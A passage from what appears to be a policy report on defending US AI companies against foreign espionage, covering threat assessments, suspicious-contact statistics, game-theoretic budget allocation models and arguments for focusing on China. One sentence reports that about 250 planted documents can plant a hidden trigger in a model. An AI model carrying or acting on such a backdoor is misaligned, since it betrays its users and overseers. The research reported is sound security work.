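The Annual Threat Assessment is newer but much less specific to espionage. It covers "the most direct, serious threats" to the country, mainly over the coming year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). That horizon is short for AI, because a rival might need more than a year to turn stolen training methods into a better model. The order of topics also reflects the president's agenda. Gabbard said the 2026 edition followed the priorities of Trump's National Security Strategy, and she discussed migration, drug gangs and Islamist terrorism before any foreign state.

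Defense One (2026) noted that AI features much more prominently in the 2026 edition than in the previous two, but more as part of other threats than as a threat attributed to a particular actor. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of cyber threats and its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticized it for hedging on specific hacking operations already under way. Details of those operations would be the most useful part of the assessment for a company deciding which adversaries to guard against, though agencies have good reason not to reveal which operations they have detected.

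### Services find most where they look most

All these rankings depend on evidence from detected operations. Suppose two foreign services each run 100 operations in a year. Investigators spend most of their time on one service and detect 40 of its operations, but only 10 of the other's. The first service then looks four times as active, although both ran the same number of operations. If officials respond by assigning more investigators to it, the gap in detections will widen the following year.

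The 2024 strategy acknowledges that "many PRC, Russian, and Iranian intelligence activities still go undetected", and their number is unknown. The FBI has a counterintelligence branch dedicated to China, so its case files probably somewhat overstate China's share of foreign intelligence activity. The most skilled services are underrepresented in the files because they leave fewer traces.

Casey said that China had stolen more of Americans' personal and business data than all other countries combined. His comparison could only include thefts that investigators had traced to a country, but detection bias is unlikely to explain a lead that large. The credit bureau Equifax detected a break-in to its own systems in 2017, and American prosecutors charged four members of China's military over it in 2020. Because the discovery did not depend on anyone watching China, such cases are better evidence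 for a ranking than cases that began with surveillance of a particular embassy, though there are still too few of them in AI to rank any country.

Investigators may also detect an operation but attribute it to the wrong country because it went through an intermediary. Casey described investors in third countries who "go to great lengths to hide their ties to hostile governments" when they buy into American start-ups. Such an investment looks Singaporean or Emirati until someone traces the money. With commercial spyware, investigators may trace the code to the firm that sold it but not to the government that used it. They can also mistake someone acting for himself for an agent of a state. The dispute in Linwei Ding's trial was over which of these he was.

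Adversaries could be even harder to rank if one of them stole a model and passed it to another. Gabbard thought the links between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were mostly bilateral and limited to selected issues. She said Iran had expected the other three to support it during two recent wars but got little or no help. On that evidence, each of the four would be more likely to keep a stolen frontier model than to share it.

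### What suspicious contact reports measure

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes some of the few regular figures on foreign attempts to obtain American technology. Employees at roughly 13,000 cleared facilities report odd contacts, such as a stranger's request for technical details, and the agency's analysts identify those that probably involve a foreign attempt to get restricted information. IANS reported that in the latest edition, which Targeted News Service listed in September 2026, incidents rose from about 2,700 to 2,900 while contact reports fell from about 32,000 to 22,000.

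The ratio of incidents to reports therefore rose from about one in twelve to more than one in eight. Employees may have become better at filtering what they report, analysts may have become more willing to call a contact an incident, or foreign services may have tried harder while companies became lax about reporting. The two totals are consistent with all three explanations.

Officials' statements show that the number of reports counted as serious depends heavily on where analysts draw the line. David Cattler, then the agency's director, said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another official put the number of credible reports at 4,000 or 5,000 a year out of 30,000, in Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries*. The published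 figure was 2,700. The officials may have meant different things by "serious" and "credible", but these counts differ by as much as 2,300, far more than the rise of 200 incidents between the last two editions.

Comparisons over a longer period are no more reliable. An earlier edition of DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counted 6,026 suspicious contact reports in the 2018 fiscal year, while HSToday gave a figure of nearly 24,000 for 2021. This does not necessarily mean that foreign spying quadrupled, because the 2018 figure covers only reports that the agency judged to have at least an even chance of involving an attempt to gain unauthorised access or compromise an employee, while the 2021 figure covers every report that companies sent in.

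The agency's own work also affects the count. It carried out a little over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. That is enough to visit just over a third of the facilities once, and a company that seldom sees an inspector may be slower to report. In January 2026 the agency began a campaign urging employees to file more reports. If the campaign works, the fiscal 2026 total will rise even if foreign services do nothing new.

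The figures are weaker still as a ranking of countries. In the edition released that January, DCSA (2026) attributed 43 per cent of reported incidents to entities from East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China and North Korea but also Japan, South Korea and other American allies. The most common method, at 28 per cent, was sending a résumé. Many people who apply for a job from abroad just want the job, and a recruiter who has just read a warning about Chinese spies is more likely to report a Chinese applicant than a French one. A security team could reasonably use the figures to learn which methods companies encounter and decide how to screen applicants, but not to determine whether China deserves half of a counterintelligence budget or nine-tenths.

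### How other countries rank their adversaries

Britain puts Russia first in its defence planning. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China "a sophisticated and persistent challenge", and described Iran and North Korea as regional disruptors. A month later the government opened a register of foreign influence with a stricter tier for the states that worried it most. Ministers put Russia and Iran in that tier, but not China. They had commercial and diplomatic reasons to avoid offending Beijing, so the omission is poor evidence that British intelligence officers thought China harmless.

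MI5, the British domestic security service, has warned about China for years. Casey cited a British announcement that Chinese operatives had used fake LinkedIn profiles to approach more than 20,000 people in Britain. Iran worries MI5 for a different reason. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that the service had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots in a year. A British official would start with Iran when protecting a dissident, but would have good reason to start with China when protecting Google DeepMind's London laboratory.

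The Dutch services openly name different countries as the main economic and military threats. The AIVD, the civilian intelligence service, said in its annual report for 2022 that China posed the greatest threat to the country's economic security. Its military counterpart, the MIVD, has described Russia as the main threat to peace in Europe. The economic ranking matters well beyond the Netherlands because the country is home to ASML, whose machines China needs to make advanced chips and cannot freely buy. For AI, the Dutch and American rankings are nearly the same, even though Dutch and American generals might disagree about which country is the greatest military threat.

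How close officials are to a threat also affects what they emphasise. When the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine summarised the American threat assessment in *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026), the headline was that Russia remained a key military threat.

China's Ministry of State Security publishes no ranking, but its public statements leave little doubt that it regards the United States as its main opponent. In October 2025 it accused the NSA of a long hacking campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time. It has also announced cases against people it accuses of spying for the CIA, Britain's MI6 and Taiwan. A Chinese AI company that took its government's advice would prepare first for American spies, and it too would have to decide how much attention to give other adversaries.

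## What allocation models show

A government should spend money where it prevents the most loss, so it cannot divide its budget just by ranking adversaries by expected loss. More spending on the most dangerous adversary may prevent little if the government has already done most of what works against it. Mathematicians, economists and engineers have studied such allocation problems for about a century, and much of the recent work concerns terrorism and computer networks. None of the models below was built for AI companies, so their value here depends on how well their assumptions fit those companies.

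### The last unit of money

The basic rule is to divide counterintelligence spending among adversaries so that the last dollar spent on each prevents the same expected loss. If one more investigator on Russian cases would prevent more loss than the least useful investigator on Chinese cases does, the government should move an investigator from Chinese cases to Russian ones. It should spend nothing on an adversary if even the first dollar would prevent less loss than the last dollar spent on the others.

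In an invented example, the principal adversary would cause an expected yearly loss of 60 without any defence, a second state 25 and a third state 15. The government has 10 units of money to spend. Spending r units on an adversary multiplies the expected loss from it by exp(−r/5), so each unit removes about 18 per cent of the remaining loss. The first unit spent on the principal adversary prevents a loss of 10.9, but the tenth prevents only 1.8, compared with 4.5 if the government spent it on the second state instead.

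Spending everything on the principal adversary leaves a total loss of 60 × exp(−2) + 25 + 15 = 48.1. Splitting the budget equally among the three adversaries leaves 100 × exp(−2/3) = 51.3, so concentration does better in this case.

The best split does better than both, leaving a total loss of 43.5. Under this formula, the loss that a little more money prevents is proportional to the loss that remains, so the total is lowest when the three remaining losses are equal. If each of them is x, an adversary with an undefended loss of L gets 5 × ln(L/x) units, and the three amounts add up to 10 when x is 14.5. The principal adversary then gets 7.1 units, the second state 2.7 and the third 0.2. The principal adversary, which accounts for 60 per cent of the undefended loss, therefore receives 71 per cent of the money.

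The number of states to cover also depends on the size of the budget. The first 4.4 units should all go on the principal adversary, because until then the remaining loss from it is larger than the second state's 25. The third state should get nothing until the budget passes about 9.5 units. A government or company with very little to spend should therefore concentrate entirely on the principal adversary and cover more states as its budget grows.

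### Adding a shared defence

Suppose the government can also buy a shared defence that works against all three states but is half as effective per unit. Spending s units on it multiplies every loss by exp(−s/10). If the government spends all 10 units this way, the total loss falls to 100 × exp(−1) = 36.8, well below the best result from adversary-specific measures.

Adversary-specific spending reduces the remaining loss from one state at a rate of one-fifth per unit, while shared spending reduces the loss from every adversary at a rate of one-tenth. Adversary-specific spending is therefore better only while its target accounts for more than half of the total remaining loss. The principal adversary initially accounts for 60 out of 100. About 2 units of spending reduce that to 40 out of 80, after which the other 8 are better spent on shared defence. The final loss is 36.0, only slightly lower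 than with shared defence alone.

The result depends on how effective the shared defence is. If it were more than 60 per cent as effective per unit as an adversary-specific measure, the government should buy nothing else. If it were less than a third as effective, the government should not buy it at all, because three separate measures would give the same protection for less money. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) found the same kind of cut-off for protection that works against both terrorists and natural disasters. Spending on this joint protection falls to zero once its unit cost exceeds the combined unit costs of the two separate protections.

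The example favours shared defences because it assumes that they work equally well against every adversary, whereas the most capable service is probably the best at getting past them. If the shared defence is only half as effective against the principal adversary as against the other two, it multiplies the loss from that adversary by exp(−s/20). Spending the whole budget on it then leaves a total loss of 51.1, which is worse than concentrating on the principal adversary. The best plan spends 5.2 units on measures against the principal adversary and 4.8 on the shared defence, leaving a loss of 41.4. Concentration is therefore easier to justify when the principal adversary can defeat ordinary security than when it is only the most active.

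A measure aimed at one adversary can still protect many targets. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, compared defences for individual targets with "overarching" protection, which included intelligence and border security. They applied their model to critical assets in Wisconsin and found that its best allocation was in some cases substantially better than the historical one. By their definition, a source inside China's Ministry of State Security is overarching, since the source's warnings could protect Google, Nvidia and OpenAI at once, though only from China.

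### When the ranking is wrong

The government may have ranked the top two adversaries in the wrong order. Suppose it plans for losses of 60 from the principal adversary, 25 from the second state and 15 from the third, but the first two figures should be reversed. The table shows the loss that remains under each plan.

| Plan | Loss if the ranking is right | Loss if the top two are reversed |
|---|---|---|
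| All 10 units on the principal adversary | 48.1 | 78.4 |
| Equal split among the three | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Best adversary-specific split (7.1, 2.7, 0.2) | 43.5 | 55.3 |
| About 2 units on the principal adversary, 8 shared | 36.0 | 41.3 |
| All 10 units shared | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Full concentration loses the most if the ranking of adversaries is reversed. The mixed plan loses much less, but it beats the purely shared plan only if the chance of a reversal is below about one in seven. A government that accounted for this chance would spend less on adversary-specific measures as it grew. It would stop buying them once the chance reached about 29 per cent, because the principal adversary would then account for only half of the total expected loss.

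Uncertainty favours wider coverage even if no shared defence exists. If the government thinks the top two states are as likely as not to be in reverse order, it should spend 5 units on each of them and nothing on the third. This is still far from an equal split among all three, because the government remains confident that the third state matters least.

### Start-up costs and expertise

All these results assume diminishing returns, meaning that each unit of spending prevents less than the one before. Work on a specific adversary often has increasing returns at first. An investigator may be of little use after studying a foreign service for three months, but after five years may recognise its methods at once.

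In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) assumed diminishing returns but acknowledged that a defence may need some minimum investment before it becomes highly cost-effective. In that case, comparing the effect of the last unit spent on each adversary can mislead. The first few units spent on a neglected country may prevent almost nothing even though a larger commitment would be worthwhile, so the government has to compare complete plans.

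In the example, suppose the first 3 units spent on any adversary pay for languages, files and training, which prevent no loss by themselves. Concentrating on the principal adversary then leaves 7 useful units and a loss of 54.8, while an equal split leaves only a third of a useful unit for each state and a loss of 93.6. A start-up cost of just over 1 unit per adversary, about a tenth of the budget, is enough to make full concentration the best way to divide money among adversary-specific measures. A shared defence with the same 3-unit start-up cost would do better still, with a loss of 49.7, because the government would pay that cost only once.

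This argument for concentration is stronger as a reason not to build a new capability than as a reason to close an old one. The United States already paid to learn about Russian intelligence during the Cold War. Dismantling that expertise would save only its upkeep, and the country would have to pay the start-up cost again if it needed the expertise later.

### Attackers who respond

The model so far assumes that each adversary's efforts stay the same whatever the government does. A real intelligence service may look at the defences and choose another way in. The same three numbers can instead represent the value to an attacker of three routes into one AI company. Recruiting an employee is worth 60, hacking the network 25 and going through a supplier 15. A single attacker uses whichever route offers the highest expected gain, and the company loses what the attacker gains.

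If the company spends all 10 units guarding against recruitment, that route is worth only 8.1 to the attacker, who hacks the network instead and gains 25. The company wastes everything it spends on this defense beyond 4.4 units, because at that point hacking is just as attractive. An equal split is even worse, since it leaves recruitment worth 30.8. The best plan is to spend 7.1, 2.7 and 0.2 units, which reduces the value of every route to 14.5. These are the same amounts as before, but here they are best because the attacker can no longer gain anything by switching routes.

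Because attackers can switch routes when one is better defended, the defender should cover several routes, though not equally. It should spend the most on the route the attacker prefers, and stop adding to that spending once the next route becomes equally attractive to the attacker.

Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved a more general version of this result. The defender distributes its resources first, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, the defender minimises the attacker's best available payoff, even if the two sides value the targets differently. The defender wants the site that is attacked to be as well protected as possible, without leaving another site more attractive to the attacker. Making the sites equally attractive achieves both. The defender's own losses affect only which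 of these equally attractive sites the attacker strikes.

A company that followed this rule would first consider what a foreign service wants from it. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, reached a similar conclusion for two targets. If the state knows which target the terrorist values more, it should give that target more security, even if the state values the other more. A company might regard its model weights as its most valuable asset, but a foreign service that lacks the chips to run them may prefer the company's training methods.

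In an earlier paper, Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how a defender should allocate resources in four settings:

- **Independent sites.** Guarding one site does nothing to protect another. Separate AI companies with separate security teams come close to this.
- **Protection for every site.** The defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or operations against the attackers, which protect all the sites if they succeed. A source inside a foreign service would belong here.
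- **Strategic and non-strategic threats.** Some harm comes from an enemy who adapts and some does not, as with bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of disease. For an AI company, the second kind might be a careless employee who exposes files by accident.
- **Unknown preferences.** The defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers. This is the usual position of a company that has detected an approach but does not know who is behind it.

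The last setting matters most for a choice among adversaries, because different states want different things. Mathews and Lowenberg explain that a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences has to consider, for each site, the loss from a successful attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that the attacker chooses that site. Strengthening one site lowers the expected loss there and raises it at the others.

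### Displacement and hedging

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this kind of displacement mathematically. An attacker can strike one of two assets, which it values at a₁ and a₂. An attack succeeds with probability p₁ on the first asset and p₂ on the second. The attacker strikes the first if a₁ × p₁ is larger than a₂ × p₂, and the second if it is smaller. The defender can spend money to lower p₁ and p₂, but has only a rough idea of a₁ and a₂.

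If the attacker is certain to strike somewhere, the chance that it chooses the first asset depends only on the ratio of p₁ to p₂. Halving both probabilities leaves its choice unchanged but makes the attack half as likely to succeed. Halving only p₁ pushes the attacker towards the second asset. If the second asset is more valuable to the defender and hard to improve, the first can therefore be too secure, and strengthening it further might be worse for the defender than wasting the money.

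Bier criticised older models in which the best strategy is to put everything into protecting the most valuable or vulnerable assets, because real decision-makers hedge in case they have guessed wrong about what attackers want. She pointed out that nobody would spend the entire American security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers may not have the virus. But in her model, as the number of similar targets grows, the chance of an attack on any one of them shrinks while the cost of protecting it stays about the same, so eventually a central defender should protect none of them individually. Security spending is worthwhile only if the defender can focus on a fairly small number of attractive targets. For AI, this supports concentrating on protecting the few companies with frontier models, but it doesn't establish that defenders should concentrate on one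 adversary country.

Separate defenders tend to overspend in Bier's model because each counts it as a success when an attacker moves on to its neighbour, even though the two together have gained nothing. If OpenAI hardened its offices and a spy went to Anthropic instead, the spending would have helped OpenAI but might have done little for the United States. Bier noted that the opposite can happen in computer security, where one firm's protection may stop a virus from reaching others. Firms then spend too little because each hopes to benefit from the others' efforts.

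Defences can also deter an attacker altogether. Bier models this with an opportunity cost, which includes the resources an attack would use, the expected retaliation and the value of attacking another defender instead. In the three-route example, an attacker with an opportunity cost of 15 would stay away if the company reduced every route to 14.5, but would still hack the network if the company had spent everything on preventing recruitment. The other defender might be an ally, however, so an operation that American security deters in San Francisco could go ahead against Google DeepMind in London.

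In Zhuang and Bier's model, the attacker chooses how hard to try. More defence can lead it to reduce its effort because the operation has become less profitable, or to increase its effort to make up for the lower chance of success. A state that badly needs American AI might try harder, so the simple examples above may overstate what spending against it would achieve.

Most of the evidence that attackers switch methods comes from terrorism, where Mathews and Lowenberg cite studies of the move from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. Intelligence services have at least as many alternatives. They can use intermediaries to get around measures aimed at a specific adversary more easily than they can get around shared defences. For example, surveillance of Chinese officers may lead their service to work through a businesswoman in Singapore, but a strict limit on who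 can copy model weights applies to her contacts too.

### Committing to a defence first

Security games model a defender with too few guards to cover every target and an attacker who chooses where to strike. In the most common version, called a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first to a random schedule. The attacker watches long enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then picks its best target. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) report in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that police at Los Angeles International Airport used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and that the US air marshals used one to choose flights.

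Random scheduling lets one team partly cover several places. Suppose an inspection team can visit only one of two laboratories each day, and an attacker would gain 60 from a successful operation at the first or 25 at the second. If the team always visits the first, the attacker gains 25 at the second. If it visits the first on a randomly chosen 71 per cent of days and the second on the rest, the attacker's expected gain is 17.6 at either. Powell's 2009 model needs no randomness because its defender can divide resources as finely as it likes.

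Airport patrols are meant to be seen, but much of counterintelligence is secret. Korzhyk and colleagues found that, under a fairly natural condition on schedules, the best schedule for a defender whom the attacker can observe is also a sound choice when the attacker cannot observe it, so the defender does not need to know which is the case. This result can fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Intelligence services routinely do so, since they can phish hundreds of employees while recruiting one and applying for jobs at another company.

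Researchers also differ on whether defenders should reveal their allocations. In Bier's model, the defender prefers to make its allocation public so that the attacker can see which targets to avoid. Mathews and Lowenberg cite later work in which secrecy may be better if neither side knows the other's capabilities. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a dilemma for defenders who know where they are weak. Extra protection at a weak site makes an attack there less harmful, but it may also show the attacker where the weakness is.

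### Defences that work against several attack types

In other models, each side divides a budget among many contests. In a Colonel Blotto game, whoever commits more resources to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the idea to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 and the name to a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. Blotto games are hard to solve, so many researchers use a simpler version, the General Lotto game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average.

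*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) compares specialised and flexible defences. In the game, the attacker has a separate budget for each type of attack, such as phishing or malware. The defender has several kinds of resource, each of which may work against one or several types of attack. The defender succeeds only if it has enough protection against every type. This condition fits the theft of model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

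In their main case there are two types of attack. The attacker has budgets Y₁ and Y₂. The defender has a specialist resource that works only against type 1 and a generalist resource that it can divide between the two. Call the total effective defence against each type z₁ and z₂. The defender's chance of success depends on the attacker's relative strength:

α = Y₁/z₁ + Y₂/z₂

The defender's chance of success is 1 − α/2 if α is 1 or less, and 1/(2α) if α is larger. Because this chance falls as α rises, the defender should divide its generalist resource to make α as small as possible. If it leaves either type of attack undefended, α becomes infinite and the chance of success falls to zero.

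In the paper's numerical comparison, the attacker's budgets are 3 and 1, and the generalist resource is 80 per cent as effective as the specialist against type 1. Suppose the defender has 2 units of specialist resource and 6 of generalist. If it can use the generalist resource only against type 2, its chance of success is 30 per cent. If it can move the resource freely, it should use about half of it against type 1, which raises its chance to 49 per cent. But if the defender has 8 specialist units instead of 2, flexibility raises the chance only from 72.9 to 73.1 per cent. Flexible defences are therefore most valuable to a defender that is short of specialists where the attack is heaviest.

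Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved the exact result for two types of attack. For five types, they found numerical upper and lower bounds that were practically identical, which strongly suggests that the result holds more widely. The model covers types of attack, not countries, so it applies to choosing among adversaries only to the extent that they use different methods. North Korea's false job applicants and China's alleged distillation campaigns call for different defences. But China, Russia and several other states all hack networks, and the same resource would defend against all of them.

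An older version of the game shows why complete coverage is expensive. If one kind of defence has to protect n weak points equally well, the attacker's relative strength is n times the ratio of its budget to the defender's. A company that doubles its number of weak points has to double its defensive resources to stay equally safe. It may be cheaper to remove some weak points, for example by storing model weights in fewer places.

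### Linked losses and cooperating adversaries

A defender who adds up the losses from each target or adversary separately can also favour the wrong ones. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives an example with a network of 20 computers. Removing either computer in one pair causes a loss of 39, while removing either computer in a second pair causes a loss of 75. A defender who simply adds these figures would guard the second pair with a probability of 66 per cent. But the first pair forms a bridge between parts of the network, and losing both of its computers causes a loss of 238, compared with 142 for the second pair. A defender who accounts for this should guard the first pair with a probability of 63 per cent.

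AI assets have similar links, since stolen weights need chips to run them and training methods need engineers to apply them. A state that takes several of these assets may therefore do more harm than the same thefts would do separately. This favours spending more to counter a state that is pursuing all of them, as American officials believe China is.

*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) studies two players who each face the same opponent in a separate Lotto game. If one player gives part of its budget to the other, they can both be better off, because the opponent has to move its own resources in response. The common opponent corresponds to a government that faces two cooperating foreign services.

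In the paper's running example, the opponent has a budget of 1 and faces two rivals. One rival has 0.4 and competes with the opponent for prizes worth 12, and the other has 1.2 and competes with it for prizes worth 10. By the paper's formulas, the opponent can expect to win 9.8 of the 22 at stake. If the richer rival gives 0.2 to the poorer one, the opponent's expected winnings drop to 8.5, even though it responds as well as it can. The richer rival's expected winnings rise from 9.0 to 9.2, and the poorer one's rise from 3.2 to 4.2.

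Hakobyan and colleagues also found that such transfers can still be worthwhile when the rivals know little about their opponent's budget, though in fewer situations. A government that ranks foreign services one at a time would miss the danger of these transfers. That danger may not be pressing today, given Tulsi Gabbard's judgement that cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is mostly limited to selected issues. If a capable service began supplying a weaker one with hacking tools, the weaker one would deserve more attention than its own record suggested.

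### The numbers missing for AI

Zhuang and Bier wrote that their model was meant for qualitative insight, because its inputs are often hard to estimate. They are at least as hard to estimate for AI. None of the studies above estimates the loss that each state would cause an undefended AI company, and the public record of detected attempts is too selective to provide that estimate.

There also appears to be no public estimate of how much loss a given amount of counterintelligence prevents. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counts suspicious contacts, and workforce data show how many counterintelligence staff companies hire, but neither measures how many thefts the work stopped. The cost of building useful expertise on another country's intelligence service is probably easier to estimate, since agencies know what they spend on languages and training, but they do not publish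 this spending in a form that outsiders could use.

Measuring displacement requires finding out whether attempts against one company rise after another improves its security. Companies would have to share records of attacks that they often keep secret, and investigators would have to recognise the same intelligence service when it used a different method.

The effectiveness of shared defences may be the easiest input to test. Companies could hire people with different levels of skill and funding to attack their systems, and record how much each new defence reduced the attackers' success. These tests would not reproduce everything a foreign service can do, especially the slow recruitment of staff, but they would help test the assumption that changed the worked example most. When the shared defence became half as effective against the principal adversary, the portion of the budget that should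 go on that adversary alone rose from a fifth to about half.

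## The case for concentrating on China

Americans who want to concentrate on China rely on some or all of five claims. China's intelligence services make the most capable effort to collect foreign AI. Chinese companies could do more with what they obtained than companies in other adversary states could. Losing AI to China would do the most damage, because it could close the American lead. Expertise on one country's intelligence services takes years to build and is of little use against another's. Defences strong enough to stop China would also stop weaker attackers.

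The claims about capability, use and loss would justify ranking China first, but not spending most of the money on countering it. That also depends on how much harm each extra dollar prevents, which is what the claims about expertise and strong defences are about.

Most of the evidence comes from think-tank papers and congressional testimony in 2025 and 2026, and some of the witnesses testified before bodies that Congress created to examine China. A witness invited to talk about China has little reason to compare it with Russia or Saudi Arabia. The evidence is therefore stronger on whether China is a serious threat than on how much greater a threat it is than other countries.

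### China's collection effort

In *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies were competing against "the largest intelligence apparatus in the world". He spent his career at the CIA and then co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He gave no figures for the comparison, and size is weak evidence of skill, since China's Ministry of State Security also handles domestic security.

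Tromblay (2025), a former US intelligence analyst, gives more detail in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The ministry works through a central office and provincial and city branches, and its Jiangsu branch has spent years pursuing American aerospace technology. American prosecutors say the Hainan branch ran a hacking campaign from 2011 to 2018, and that university staff helped it find hackers, as well as linguists to interpret the stolen documents. If so, the branch stole more than its own staff could read. The armed forces also have their own hackers, and the United States charged five of them in 2014.

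Chinese companies, which must by law help the intelligence services, add to this capacity. Tromblay cites Atlantic Council researchers who found that the ministry collects newly discovered software flaws from private companies and almost certainly assesses them for use in attacks. He also cites an American indictment that describes a bonus scheme Huawei began in 2013 for employees who obtained competitors' confidential information.

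Many of these details come from charges against people who remain in China, so no court has tested them. But the cases cover more than a decade, several branches and many industries, and they support the claim that China has a large and experienced collection effort.

The evidence specific to AI is thinner. Lyons, Feith and Mahmood all cited Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, but they spoke before a judge set aside the espionage counts in August. Mahmood testified for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He said in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, but the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors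 said that Ding began copying files while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Mahmood also told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier model weights. His source is a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which relied on unnamed people. As he reports it, their belief is about "nation-state adversaries" in general, so it is not evidence about China in particular.

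American specialists also disagree about how centrally China directs its collection. Paul Moore, a former senior China analyst at the FBI, compared it to tourists each picking up a few grains of sand from a beach. Tromblay thinks the cases point to deliberate targeting. For example, three thefts hit Apple's self-driving car project. The Jiangsu branch hacked a maker of small turbines, and several years later an engineer stole turbine technology from General Electric. The turbine cases are better evidence because an intelligence service took part in at least one of them. The Apple thefts could just as well reflect a boom in Chinese car start-ups, all of which wanted the same engineers.

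Whether the ministry directs the theft affects what counterintelligence can achieve. If the ministry gives its officers a list of AI secrets to obtain, an American source who sees the list can help warn every company that holds them. If engineers steal on their own initiative and look for a buyer later, a source in the ministry has no list to report.

AI could expand China's collection effort. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's CSET, described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, to attack real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the system could try many of them. Lohn said in April 2026 that the danger was still "more hypothetical than realized". Weaker intelligence services can use the same kind of system, which could narrow China's advantage.

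### What China could do with stolen AI

China has AI companies close to the American frontier, experienced engineers and a fair amount of computing power. No other hostile state has all three.

Lohn questions how much China wants American models. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while Chinese companies seek wide use by offering free models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many tasks. China blocks American AI services. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the advanced chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Beijing may fear that the United States would cut off its supply in a crisis, or that American models contain hidden triggers. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can put such a trigger into a model.

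Members of Congress who favour a hard line on China also worry about the spread of Chinese AI models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

Even so, a country competing to get its AI widely used can gain from theft. Distillation is a cheap way to make a good-enough model without stealing the original's weights, and each such model takes business from the American company that paid to develop the original. The loss is mainly commercial.

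Lohn also thinks the motive for stealing the weights themselves is growing, mainly because models are useful for hacking. When he testified, Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Companies such as Anthropic also held lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws. An intelligence service could exploit such a list immediately, even if its country had no AI industry, so China has little advantage over Russia in using these lists.

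Stolen designs are also of limited use without know-how. According to Lohn, for example, it takes decades of experience to keep the machines that print the most advanced chips running. But companies now write down much more of this know-how so that their AI agents can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

China's shortage of chips protects American companies' markets better than it protects American secrets from a hacker with a stolen AI model. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google does. That could still run many copies of a stolen model, which would be ample for several thousand hackers, analysts and weapons designers, but not for hundreds of millions of customers.

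Efficient training methods are especially valuable to a country that is short of chips. Suppose an American company trains a model in three months, and a Chinese rival uses the same method with a tenth of the computing power. The rival needs 30 months. Stealing a method that halves the computation would save the rival 15 months, while inventing it would have saved the American company only six weeks. Such methods therefore deserve more protection from China than the usual focus on weights suggests.

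Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, August 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Renting is less suitable for running a stolen model, because the thief would have to copy it to servers that someone else controls.

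### How much of the lead a theft could close

Estimates of the American lead vary. Mahmood used a figure of seven months in April 2026, and Fist and colleagues used eight. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. By December the gap had narrowed on at least one measure. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released.

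America's lead over China roughly limits how much China could gain by stealing model weights. If China is eight months behind, it would probably match today's best American model in eight months anyway, so stealing that model would give it about eight months' extra use. If the gap is three months, it would gain much less. The gain could last longer if the stolen model helped Chinese engineers build the next one, or if they also took the methods used to train it.

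Fist and colleagues think the United States could extend its lead to more than two years by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, stopping covert distillation, protecting model weights and making data centres easier to build. They estimate that ending distillation would add about seven months, but that number comes from the industry, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. If the plan worked, a theft of weights could erase a lead of two years instead of a few months, so protecting weights from China would become more urgent.

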